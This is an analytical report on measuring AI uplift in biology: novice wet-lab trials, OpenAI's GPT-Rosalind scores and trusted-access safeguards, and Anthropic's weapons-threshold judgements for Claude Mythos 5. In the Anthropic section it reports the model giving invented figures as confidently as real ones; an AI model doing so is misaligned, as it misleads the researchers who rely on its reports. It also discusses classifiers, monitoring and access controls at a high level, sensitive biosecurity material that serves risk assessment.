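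Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
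| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval in the table includes 1, which means no difference, so none of these results alone establishes that AI helped. The best evidence of help is in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference is statistically significant, but the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely.

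Cell culture was also easier for beginners than the researchers had expected. It depends on tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the control group learned it from the internet. This lends some support to the view that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than it seems.

Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final step of cloning. These 21 leads are far from independent, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the four before it, so an early lead shows up again at later steps. The results still suggest that AI helped people get started and get further before they failed.

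### Why the steps improved and the workflow didn't

Only nine people finished the core sequence, so luck had a large influence on which group did better. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 153 people would have been plenty to detect a difference of that size. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes the data in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as evidence against a large effect and says a larger sample would be needed to determine the actual effect.

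Which step the AI helped with also mattered. In the AI group, 53 people succeeded at cell culture, compared with 42 in the control group, but only 12 succeeded at cloning, compared with 14. Nobody could finish the sequence without cloning, so the extra successes in cell culture could raise the number who finished only if the same people also managed to clone. The models did badly at cloning, often producing wrong DNA sequences and recommending the wrong reagents. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the control group, but they weren't much quicker to request the right ones.

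If success at each task were independent of success at the others, 1.2% of the control group and 2.0% of the AI group would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher in both groups, probably because the same capable and persistent people tended to succeed at every task. Multiplying the three success rates also predicts a clear advantage for the AI group, which did not appear. A higher average success rate on one task does little to raise completion of the whole project if the people who benefit then fail at the next task.

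Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data than the headline comparison, and the most likely interpretation is that AI helps modestly. But the researchers chose it after the trial, and the range includes the possibility that AI doesn't help.

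The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many participants would complete the core sequence. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% without AI and 40% with it.

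The trial is strong evidence against the forecast when it is expressed as a difference, but not when it is expressed as a ratio. A rise from 12% to 27% is a gain of 15 percentage points, which is very unlikely given the trial's confidence interval for the difference, from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. But the same rise multiplies the completion rate by 2.25, and the trial can't exclude that. So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn large numbers of novices into competent virus builders, but poor evidence that they didn't double a small number. A firm that wants to train technicians needs AI to help large numbers of novices, while a security agency might worry about a small number doubling if enough people were trying to build viruses.

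Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the results. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. A shift this small seems about right for one trial of one kind of user.

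### GPT-5 and trained scientists

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment on the benefits of AI help. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to see whether GPT-5 could improve a standard protocol for molecular cloning, the task most of the novices had failed.

In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations on the reaction that joins the DNA. Scientists carried them out and reported the results, and GPT-5 used the best results to propose the next batch. There were five rounds and 44 reactions in total. In a separate round, the scientists tested 13 of the model's ideas for the following stage, in which bacteria take up the DNA. Apart from answering clarifying questions, nobody steered the model.

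The best combination yielded 79 times as many correct clones as the original protocol from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change in the second stage, which raised the yield 36-fold by itself. The change to the joining reaction, which OpenAI considers more novel, raised the yield 2.6-fold.

The 79-fold gain is a comparison of two protocols, not of scientists with and without AI. No second team spent the same five rounds on the problem without a model, and such a team might have found very little or found the simple change quickly. The gain therefore doesn't measure uplift and isn't comparable to the ratio of 1.42 from the novice trial.

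The gain looks reliable for the set-up tested. The scientists ran each reaction only once in the first screening, and many of the eight best showed smaller effects when retested. The final figure comes from three repeat experiments, so it is less likely to be inflated in this way. OpenAI says that the improvements are specific to its experimental set-up, and it doesn't expect the new joining reaction to replace the simpler standard one for most purposes. Higher yields matter most to projects that need huge collections of clones, such as protein engineering, and a 79-fold gain in yield doesn't make research 79 times faster for a laboratory that needs only one correct clone.

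GPT-5 succeeded at improving cloning, yet in the novice trial the models of the same summer gave poor advice about it. The people may account for much of the difference. Red Queen Bio's scientists could run an unfamiliar protocol, compare it with a known one and measure which was better. A bad suggestion cost them one reaction out of a batch, and the measurements weeded it out. A novice who received the wrong DNA sequence often had no way to tell, and the error could block the whole task. For the same reason, deferring to the model was a good strategy on the computer tasks, where it was usually a better judge than the novice, and a riskier one at the bench. (The problems differed as well. GPT-5 was raising the yield of a simple reaction that already worked, whereas the novices had to choose the right pieces of DNA for two plasmids and assemble them without a mistake.)

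OpenAI presented this result as a sign that AI could speed up research, and also used it to inform its biosecurity risk assessments, which is why it chose a harmless experimental system.

### What each design can show

| Kind of study | Who did the work | Result | What the study leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single questions (VCT) | A model alone | o3 scored 43.8%, virologists 22.1% | Whether a person can use the answer |
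| Written plans (UK AI Security Institute) | Non-experts | 4.7 times the odds of a workable protocol | Carrying out the plan |
| Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Novices | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | Materials, equipment and manual skill |
| Physical work (Hong and colleagues) | Novices | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Getting materials, and joining the tasks into one project |
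| Protocol improvement (OpenAI) | GPT-5 and trained scientists | 79 times the yield of the original protocol | What the scientists would have achieved alone |

The measured help shrinks as the work done by novices gets closer to a real project. Part of this decline is probably real, since each design adds obstacles that a model can't remove by answering questions. Part of it may be statistical, because an eight-week trial yields one result per person on each task, while a written test yields dozens. The designs also differ in their models, participants and time limits, so the table doesn't show how much each additional obstacle reduces the help.

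The novice trials and OpenAI's experiment are each relevant to both legitimate science and misuse. A new laboratory technician or a first-year student is a novice, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that AI might get them through cell culture about a week sooner. A trained biologist who meant harm would be more like Red Queen Bio's scientists, and would be able to test a model's suggestions and discard the bad ones. A null result for novices is therefore weak evidence about how much AI would help that attacker or a drug company's experienced staff.

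Randomised trials with experts doing laboratory work would help to answer both questions. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors argues that researchers should start piloting such trials now. These trials are harder to run because expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

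### Old trials and new models

Four new leading models came out while the novice trial was under way. According to the METR post, companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing training and planning a release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks to run and far longer to set up. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. VCT scores have risen a good deal since the trial, so its results are evidence about much weaker models than the current ones.

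The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that companies run on each model in between. Finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, which is less than the $2.9 million the post gives for LAB-Bench but well above its estimate of $0.4 million for VCT. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a later trial reveals a danger.

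Defenders of the trials can reply that newer benchmarks still don't measure physical work. Both groups in the novice trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text doesn't. By the end of the trial, the AI users thought the models were less helpful than they had in week two, while the control group, which didn't have the models, thought more highly of their help than before.

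A middle position is that the models could already do more than novices got out of them. The METR post points out that a trial measures a model and its users together, and that users may be slow to learn. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can examine a photograph of a failed experiment. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, weren't significantly more successful at cell culture, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much.

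Which side is right depends on what stopped people, and that differed between tasks. In cloning, the models gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and better models should make fewer of these errors. Cloning was also one of the two tasks that most limited the completion rate. If everyone in the AI group had succeeded at cloning and nothing else had changed, up to 14 of the 77 could have finished the core sequence, because 14 succeeded at virus production. That would be 18%, nearly three times the control group's rate. So the trial's most quoted finding, the null result for the whole workflow, is also the one that newer models are most likely to have made out of date.

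Progress on the physical side of laboratory work may be slower, but there has been some. In OpenAI's experiment, a robot ran an early version of GPT-5's protocol from plain-English instructions. It achieved a 2.13-fold improvement over the standard method, compared with 2.39-fold when people ran the protocol, but produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as they did.

Active Site intends to repeat its trial. After seeing the first results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only 7% of the AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. A much higher completion rate would mean that the models' mistakes had been the main obstacle. If cloning improved but the completion rate stayed near 6%, the case for physical bottlenecks would be much stronger.

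## GPT-Rosalind: laboratory troubleshooting reported as benefit and as risk

Trials with people take months, so a developer about to release a model usually has to rely on test scores. OpenAI did so in June 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of its general model GPT-5.5 with extra training on life science data. In the system card, OpenAI sorted the model's biology scores into two groups. Four tests measure "beneficial capability", meaning how well the model does the research work OpenAI built it for. Six others provide evidence for the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking abilities that could lead to severe harm. Both groups include a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

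### Labwork Bench and TroubleshootingBench

The benefit-side test, Labwork Bench, measures whether a model can connect a change in a laboratory protocol with a change in the result. The protocols are ones that scientists use, and the purposes range from troubleshooting to optimisation. OpenAI describes the data as proprietary, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

TroubleshootingBench is the test on the risk side, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 48.44% on it. PhD scientists in virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering wrote the test. If they adapted a protocol from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. Independent experts then reviewed the questions.

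Both tests therefore consist of questions about real bench work whose answers a model can't look up. They differ in scope, since TroubleshootingBench covers only failed experiments. They may also differ in subject, but the card doesn't specify which fields Labwork Bench covers or how many questions it has.

Rosalind scored 63.2% on Labwork Bench, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, and 53.31% on TroubleshootingBench, compared with 44.1%. It made about a sixth fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on each test. The gain in points was larger on TroubleshootingBench (9.2 against 7.4) because GPT-5.5 had made more errors there (55.9% against 44.2%). Rosalind also used about 5% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on Labwork Bench, so it didn't gain there by thinking for longer.

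The simplest explanation is that the extra training improved one skill that both tests measure. OpenAI says the risk tests measure "related but distinct" capabilities. If the capabilities were distinct, a model could improve at one without the other, but in this pair the new model improved at both. Two models are a small sample, and two unrelated scores would move in the same direction half the time by chance. But OpenAI's marketing also suggests that the skill is the same. Its launch announcement lists wet lab troubleshooting among the areas in which the new model is better for customers, and a product page offers scientists help to "troubleshoot protocols". It's hard to see how this differs from the skill TroubleshootingBench measures.

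OpenAI also explains in the card that it compares the risk scores with thresholds for severe harm and uses them to choose safeguards, whereas the benefit scores show whether the product does its job. This distinction concerns how the company uses the scores. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan published the same month, makes a different distinction for biodefence users. It excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more harmful, from approved uses, and the exclusion explicitly covers troubleshooting such research. The same help with a failed experiment is therefore allowed or forbidden depending on the experiment's purpose.

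Some of the gain might come from fewer refusals, since OpenAI trained Rosalind, unlike GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how it scored refusals on these tests. However, SecureBio saw no refusals when it gave GPT-5.5 the Virology Capabilities Test, so the effect is probably small.

### Which scores rose

| Test | Listed as | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change in points |
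| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicinal chemistry | Benefit | 25.1% | 27.5% | +2.4 |
| Genomics analysis | Benefit | 20.4% | 21.6% | +1.2 |
| LifeSciBench | Benefit | 58.8% | 63.4% | +4.6 |
| Labwork Bench | Benefit | 55.8% | 63.2% | +7.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Risk | 44.1% | 53.31% | +9.2 |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | Risk | 78.3% | 81.1% | +2.8 |
| Picking working protein binders | Risk | 0.4% | 3.13% | +2.7 |
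| DNA design | Risk | 13.82% | 13.64% | −0.2 |
| ProtocolQA | Risk | 37.3% | 36.4% | −0.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Risk | 53.7% | 51.2% | −2.5 |

The largest gain in the card is on a risk test. OpenAI writes that Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology, although OpenAI's own figures also show Rosalind slightly lower on ProtocolQA and DNA design. Both differences seem small enough to treat as ties. Rosalind won on 75 of the DNA test's 550 prompts and GPT-5.5 won on 76, and the gap on ProtocolQA is about one question out of 108.

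The virology score didn't rise, and OpenAI's explanation is that it did not specifically train Rosalind on virology or on the creation of biological threats. If that is the reason, developers could choose training data that makes a model better at drug discovery without adding to its knowledge of viruses. This would increase the benefit without increasing the hazard, even before anyone adds a safeguard.

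The evidence for this is weak, partly because the difference is small. If we treat the questions as a random sample of all the questions OpenAI could have asked, the standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its random error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the score and $n$ is the number of questions. This gives about 4.6 percentage points for ProtocolQA and 4.0 for TroubleshootingBench. If OpenAI used all 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, the figure for virology is 2.8 points, more than the whole decline. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than this, since a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, but calculating how much more precise would take question-by-question results that aren't in the card.

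The card's result for GPT-5.5 Pro shows how noisy ProtocolQA scores are. GPT-5.5 Pro spends roughly ten times as much computation on its answers as GPT-5.5, yet it scored slightly lower, at 36.73%. Extra computation should not make a model worse at fixing protocols, so a difference of a point or less on this test should be treated as noise. The same caution applies to virology, where SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and OpenAI measured 53.7% for GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's questions.

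Even if the decline in virology is real, it could have causes that offer no protection. Many virology questions include an image, and Rosalind may have become slightly worse at reading those images. Training a model further on one subject can also accidentally erode its skill at others, and the next version might undo that loss. A developer that leaves the skill at this level avoids making the risk worse, but the model was already outscoring virologists, and Rosalind's 51.2% is still more than twice their score on such questions.

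TroubleshootingBench could provide a better test of selective training. Its protocols come from four fields, so OpenAI could report a score for each. If Rosalind improved at protein engineering but not at virology, on questions of the same kind and format, the case for choosing training data carefully would be much stronger. The result would be noisy, because an even split would leave only 39 questions per field.

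Selective training looks more promising for knowledge about particular organisms than for troubleshooting, because a model that learns to diagnose a contaminated culture for a cancer researcher can do it for anyone. The multiple-choice test supports this a little. It covers all five stages of creating a biological threat and focuses on practical obstacles, and Rosalind's score rose by 2.8 points without training aimed at that purpose.

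### What "High" required

OpenAI treats Rosalind as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model might give a novice real help in creating a known threat. This is below Critical, the framework's more severe level. The company bases its judgement on the six risk tests together, not on any single score.

Rosalind would have been classified as High even without its nine-point gain on TroubleshootingBench, because GPT-5.5 was already at that level. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, ChatGPT agent was the first model to receive this label, in July 2025. A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and further progress has no formal effect until the model approaches Critical.

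OpenAI set a separate level of concern for two of the tests. One is the protein test, in which the model is given five candidate proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target. The candidates closely resemble each other, and AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, scores them all highly, but only one binds. The model has structure files, a computer and a browser, and isn't told how many of them bind. Many drugs work by binding to a protein, but OpenAI thinks offensive uses of AI would probably also require expert knowledge of how a protein's sequence determines its function.

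The level of concern is a score of 50% correct. Because errors compound over a long project, OpenAI expects a real change in what people can do only when the success rate of each step is fairly high. This reasoning is sound, but it supports a high threshold in general, not 50% specifically. A laboratory that can test all five candidates doesn't need the model to pick the right one, whether it belongs to a drug company or a well-equipped attacker.

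OpenAI reports the result as "pass@4", which normally means that the model gets credit if any one of four attempts is right. Someone who named one of the five candidates at random each time would be right at least once in four attempts 59% of the time, which is above the 50% level of concern. Yet Rosalind scored 3.13%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored zero. Presumably the models often name several candidates because all five look good. If so, a future model could cross the 50% level by learning to name just one, without any new insight into proteins.

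The other level of concern applies to DNA design. The model starts with a random sequence of 3,000 DNA letters and has to change it so that a particular transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off, binds to it strongly. Prediction software scores the result, and OpenAI compares it with the output of Ledidi, a design program it chose for being simple, freely available and competitive at many tasks of this kind. The level of concern is an 80% win rate against Ledidi. OpenAI reasons that such sequences could let people alter gene activity through gene editing.

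This is a sensible measure of marginal risk. Neither an attacker nor a gene therapy company has a reason to use a model that loses to free software six times out of seven. A model that wins half the time would be about as good as the free program, so winning 80% of the time means it is clearly better, although OpenAI doesn't justify the exact figure.

These are the only two tests in the card with a numerical level of concern, and Rosalind's scores are far from either level. The card gives no such level for TroubleshootingBench, the test on which Rosalind improved most, though GPT-5.5 had already scored well above the 36.4% expert mark that OpenAI used for Astra three months later.

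### The decision to restrict access and remove the blocks

GPT-5.5 and Rosalind have the same risk label, but OpenAI released them under very different conditions. The company's widely available flagship models have automated monitors that can block an unsafe answer while the model is producing it, but Rosalind doesn't. Anyone with access can ask Rosalind an advanced biology question and expect an answer, though it still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help somebody make a biological weapon.

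OpenAI relies mainly on controlling who gets access. An applicant organisation needs a legitimate life science mission, a credible use for the model, good governance and the ability to keep the model secure. Companies and other non-government applicants also go through business verification and compliance screening, while government teams working on biosecurity and public health have a separate route. Contracts require approved customers to limit the model to staff who need it, remove access when the need ends, and have controls against misuse by their own employees.

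After granting access, OpenAI monitors for misuse. Classifiers flag activity for review instead of stopping it. Reviewers can also consider information from the customer and ask whether the work fits the purpose OpenAI approved. If it doesn't, the company can demand changes, narrow the customer's access or revoke it.

The case for this arrangement is that a classifier can't identify the user. After vetting, nearly all users are scientists, so almost every blocked answer would be a false positive. Review after the fact also suits biology better than hacking, because a harmful experiment takes weeks and an investigator may have time to step in.

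The obvious weakness of revoking access is that the person keeps whatever the model has already explained. The threshold also concerns novices, although the customers are trained scientists with laboratories. A malicious insider at an approved organisation could discard Rosalind's bad suggestions, as Red Queen Bio's team did with GPT-5's, and would get far more out of the model than a novice would. Such people are surely rare, but the card has no estimate of how rare, and no figures for how many applicants OpenAI rejects or how often its monitoring finds anything.

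OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approved the plan on the basis of risk alone, after finding that it sufficiently mitigated the risk of severe harm. The card covers both benefit and risk, but it doesn't weigh the gain on Labwork Bench against the gain on TroubleshootingBench. The framework doesn't seem to require this, since it allows the release of a model with adequate safeguards whatever the size of its benefits. The benefits matter earlier, when the company decides that a biology model is worth building and that scientists shouldn't have to put up with refusals. In the June action plan, OpenAI says that evaluation "must cover both sides of the ledger", meaning both the risk of misuse and the improvement in defence.

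In the same plan, OpenAI gives another reason to release the model. It expects these abilities to spread whatever it does, and it wants defenders to use them before less responsible people can do harm with similar ones. In May, OpenAI had opened Rosalind to selected government partners in the United States and allied countries, and offered sponsored access to developers of defensive tools. The first users included Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up the development of vaccines against epidemic threats. How much such work offsets the hazard depends on how many customers do it, and most drug discovery isn't biodefence.

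### From preview to product

Rosalind left research preview on 11 September 2026, and published prices took effect on 5 October. OpenAI's update describes the model as available globally to eligible organisations, so "general" availability still means trusted access. OpenAI had already begun accepting organisations worldwide in June. It had also started offering a workspace managed by OpenAI to qualified organisations without an enterprise account.

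In the update, OpenAI commits to keep giving eligible organisations the latest Rosalind models as it releases them. A laboratory that passed the review when the model scored 53.31% on TroubleshootingBench can expect to receive a successor whose score nobody knew at the time. This spares scientists from reapplying every few months, but it means that either the review has to establish that an organisation can be trusted with a more capable model than the current one, or OpenAI has to reconsider its customers when the capabilities change.

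The programme widened again on 15 October, when OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible university laboratories. This probably adds a lot of benefit per dollar, since academic scientists do much of the basic research and often can't afford specialised tools. It may also make the security conditions harder to enforce, because students and visiting researchers come and go, and few university laboratories have a security department like a drug company's.

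### The October card

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, still lists medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied life science research under benefits, but it drops Labwork Bench. It keeps ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, the multiple-choice test and the virology questions under risks. Customers who want to know how well the new model troubleshoots experiments now have to look in the risk evidence.

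OpenAI also replaced the two tests that had numerical levels of concern. In place of protein binding and DNA design, the addendum has four new tests:

- whether changes to a viral shell used in gene therapy leave it able to assemble and carry its DNA
- how changes affect the function of SHP2, a human protein that cancer researchers study as a drug target
- which coronaviruses can enter cells through ACE2, the human protein that the COVID-19 virus uses
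- how plasmids and phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, evolve together

These subjects are closer to whole research problems than the June tests were, and most have an obvious medical use. For instance, knowing which animal coronaviruses could enter human cells helps public health agencies decide which ones to watch, but it could also help someone choose a virus to misuse. Because the tests changed, nobody can compare Rosalind-6 with the 50% and 80% levels that OpenAI published five months earlier unless the company also reruns the old tests.

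The safeguards in the addendum still begin with trust-based access. A section on "model behavior and system safeguards" replaces June's section on "model-level boundaries". The new title suggests protections around the model as well as in its training, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI has started to block answers in real time. The risk evaluations now have separate sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which OpenAI covered briefly in June by referring to GPT-5.5.

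OpenAI's other biology publications that autumn also moved skills between the two categories. On 6 November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks to measure how much AI agents can help scientists interpret failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI also included a test of usefulness in the system card for its next flagship. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes this test from the biology evaluations, a test of whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test. Protein binding moved in the other direction, from a proxy for offensive capability in June to a scientific achievement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* on 24 November, which presented laboratory evidence that the models' designs bind to five targets.

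## Claude Fable 5: a gene therapy test and the decision to block biology

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had ever made generally available. With it, Anthropic published results from a test similar to the viral shell test that OpenAI listed almost five months later as risk evidence for GPT-Rosalind-6. Anthropic saw the results as a sign that the model could help develop gene therapies, and also as a reason to keep most people from using it for biology.

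### The shell of a harmless virus

Adeno-associated virus, or AAV, doesn't make people ill. Gene therapy companies use its protein shell to carry DNA into a patient's cells. They modify the shell to make it a better carrier, but a modification is useless if it stops the shell from assembling.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a test in which models estimated the probability that each of 1,000 modified shells would assemble. The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics provided the shell sequences, which it had never published, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Each model got no examples from the same set to learn from and could submit its answers only once.

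The score is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen shell that works than to a randomly chosen one that fails. Leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{works}} > s_{\text{fails}})$$

where $s$ is the model's estimate and AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Two working shells and two failed ones make four pairs, and a model that orders three of the pairs correctly scores 0.75.

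Anthropic ran each model eight times under each of five conditions. In the simplest, the model had only its own knowledge and ordinary programming tools. In another, it could also use ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences instead of text. In the other three, it had to train its own protein model on public data: sequences from a different type of AAV, a general protein collection, or both.

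The baseline was ESM-2 used in a simple way, without a chatbot's help. Anthropic had no human scores for comparison. It counted a result as notable if a model beat this baseline by reasoning alone, and every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 did. Mythos 5 had the highest median score in all five conditions. Anthropic shows the scores in a chart and discusses only the rankings in the text.

The models differed most when they were given the public AAV data, which came from a different type of the virus, so a model that relied on it could learn the wrong patterns. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 all did worse with this data than under the simpler conditions. Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, declined less, and Mythos 5's performance held steady. Anthropic interprets Mythos 5's result as better scientific judgement, because the model was less easily misled by a poor source.

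Anthropic wrote in its launch post that its models had beaten specialised protein models at a task it had never explicitly trained them for. It described this ability as promising for gene therapy research, but warned that the same capability "in the wrong hands, could enable the design of dangerous viruses".

Both interpretations depend on using the model as a filter. Suppose one modified shell in ten assembles, and a laboratory can afford to make 100. If it picks them at random, about ten will work. If 30 of the model's 100 top-ranked shells work, the laboratory gets three times as many for the same money. Anyone modifying another virus would save as much if the model ranked that virus's shells equally well.

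The test is more direct evidence of benefit than of hazard, because AAV is the virus that gene therapy companies use and Dyno's sequences were relevant to treatments. A weapon maker would need a different virus and would care about properties that are harder to predict than whether the shell holds together. Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this context, and the test as an early indicator that is necessary but not sufficient.

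The launch post also makes the result look newer than it was by crediting "Mythos-class" models with beating the protein models. According to the system card, Opus 4.8 had beaten the baseline too, and Anthropic would send Fable's biology questions to that model. So this comparison can't explain why Fable needed a block that Opus didn't. A better, though much less striking, reason is that Mythos 5 stayed steady when given misleading data.

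### The same kind of test at OpenAI

OpenAI's test for GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same name as Anthropic's, "AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction", and OpenAI's system card lists it only among the risk evaluations. This is surprising for a model built for drug discovery, whose customers could include gene therapy companies.

The two companies classified another Dyno test differently. In it, a model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences, and then designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. OpenAI's April launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*, lists a Dyno test of RNA prediction and design under "industry evaluations", alongside benchmarks of useful research. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reported that the model's top ten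 predictions ranked in the 95th percentile of human experts.

Anthropic used its RNA test as evidence about novel weapons. Mythos 5 did better than the 90th percentile of the human participants at prediction, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best human. When Anthropic gave the models more time and reports from eight earlier attempts, Mythos 5 improved and had the best results of any model on most measures. Anthropic's percentile isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which covers only the model's top ten predictions. A pharmaceutical company and a security agency would both want to know about a model that ranks with the best specialists on the market. Each developer decided whether to report that result in its sales pages or its risk pages.

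### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic (2023) sets its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised several times. A model reaches *CB-1* if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe. A model reaches *CB-2* if it can do the job of the scarce experts whose absence now stops a well-funded team from developing novel weapons.

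Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1, as it had several earlier models. Three automated tests informed this judgement. Mythos 5 had mixed results on the one about screening DNA orders and did not reach the lower of the test's two levels of concern. The results of the other two follow.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Level Anthropic calls notable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
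| Long virology task 2 | 0.91 | not stated | 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.221 (expert average) |

The newer model did slightly worse than the older one on two of these measures. Anthropic attributes the lower score on the first virology task to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric gave marks for. This explanation is reasonable, but the tests didn't determine the model's classification. Anthropic was going to classify it as CB-1 unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary, because it hadn't been able to rule out CB-1 for weaker models.

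CB-2 was much harder to judge, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the border. The strongest evidence that the model might have crossed it came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The judges estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

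Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to establish this. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five, so the result fits the claim, but it also fits a small remaining advantage for specialists. No team worked without AI, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. The 72.5 days figure is the judges' guess. The exercise is direct evidence of a benefit, and it counts towards a weapons threshold only if we assume that a model that can replace a plant pathologist can also replace a weapons expert.

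The third piece of evidence, after the crop exercise and the shell test, came from experts who tried to misuse the model under controlled conditions. They called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have hired a specialist to do.

Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 mainly for two reasons. The model rarely produced ideas the reviewers considered new, and it favoured over-complicated designs. It also showed poor judgement. It sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan but carried the plan out anyway, and it underestimated how errors build up over a long project. In one trial, five teams drew up plans for catastrophic attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. The chemists found that the model gave invented figures as confidently as those it had looked up.

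These weaknesses are serious for a team with no expert to catch the mistakes, but matter less to a team that has one. Anthropic expects the model to give significant, time-saving help "even (or perhaps especially) to experts in biology". It concluded that Mythos 5 could probably help well-resourced expert teams develop novel weapons faster and materially raise their chances of success, but could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. It rated the resulting catastrophic risk as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

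### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Whether that conclusion puts a model above or below CB-2 depends on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic had just changed. The change took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the launch of Fable 5, in version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report.

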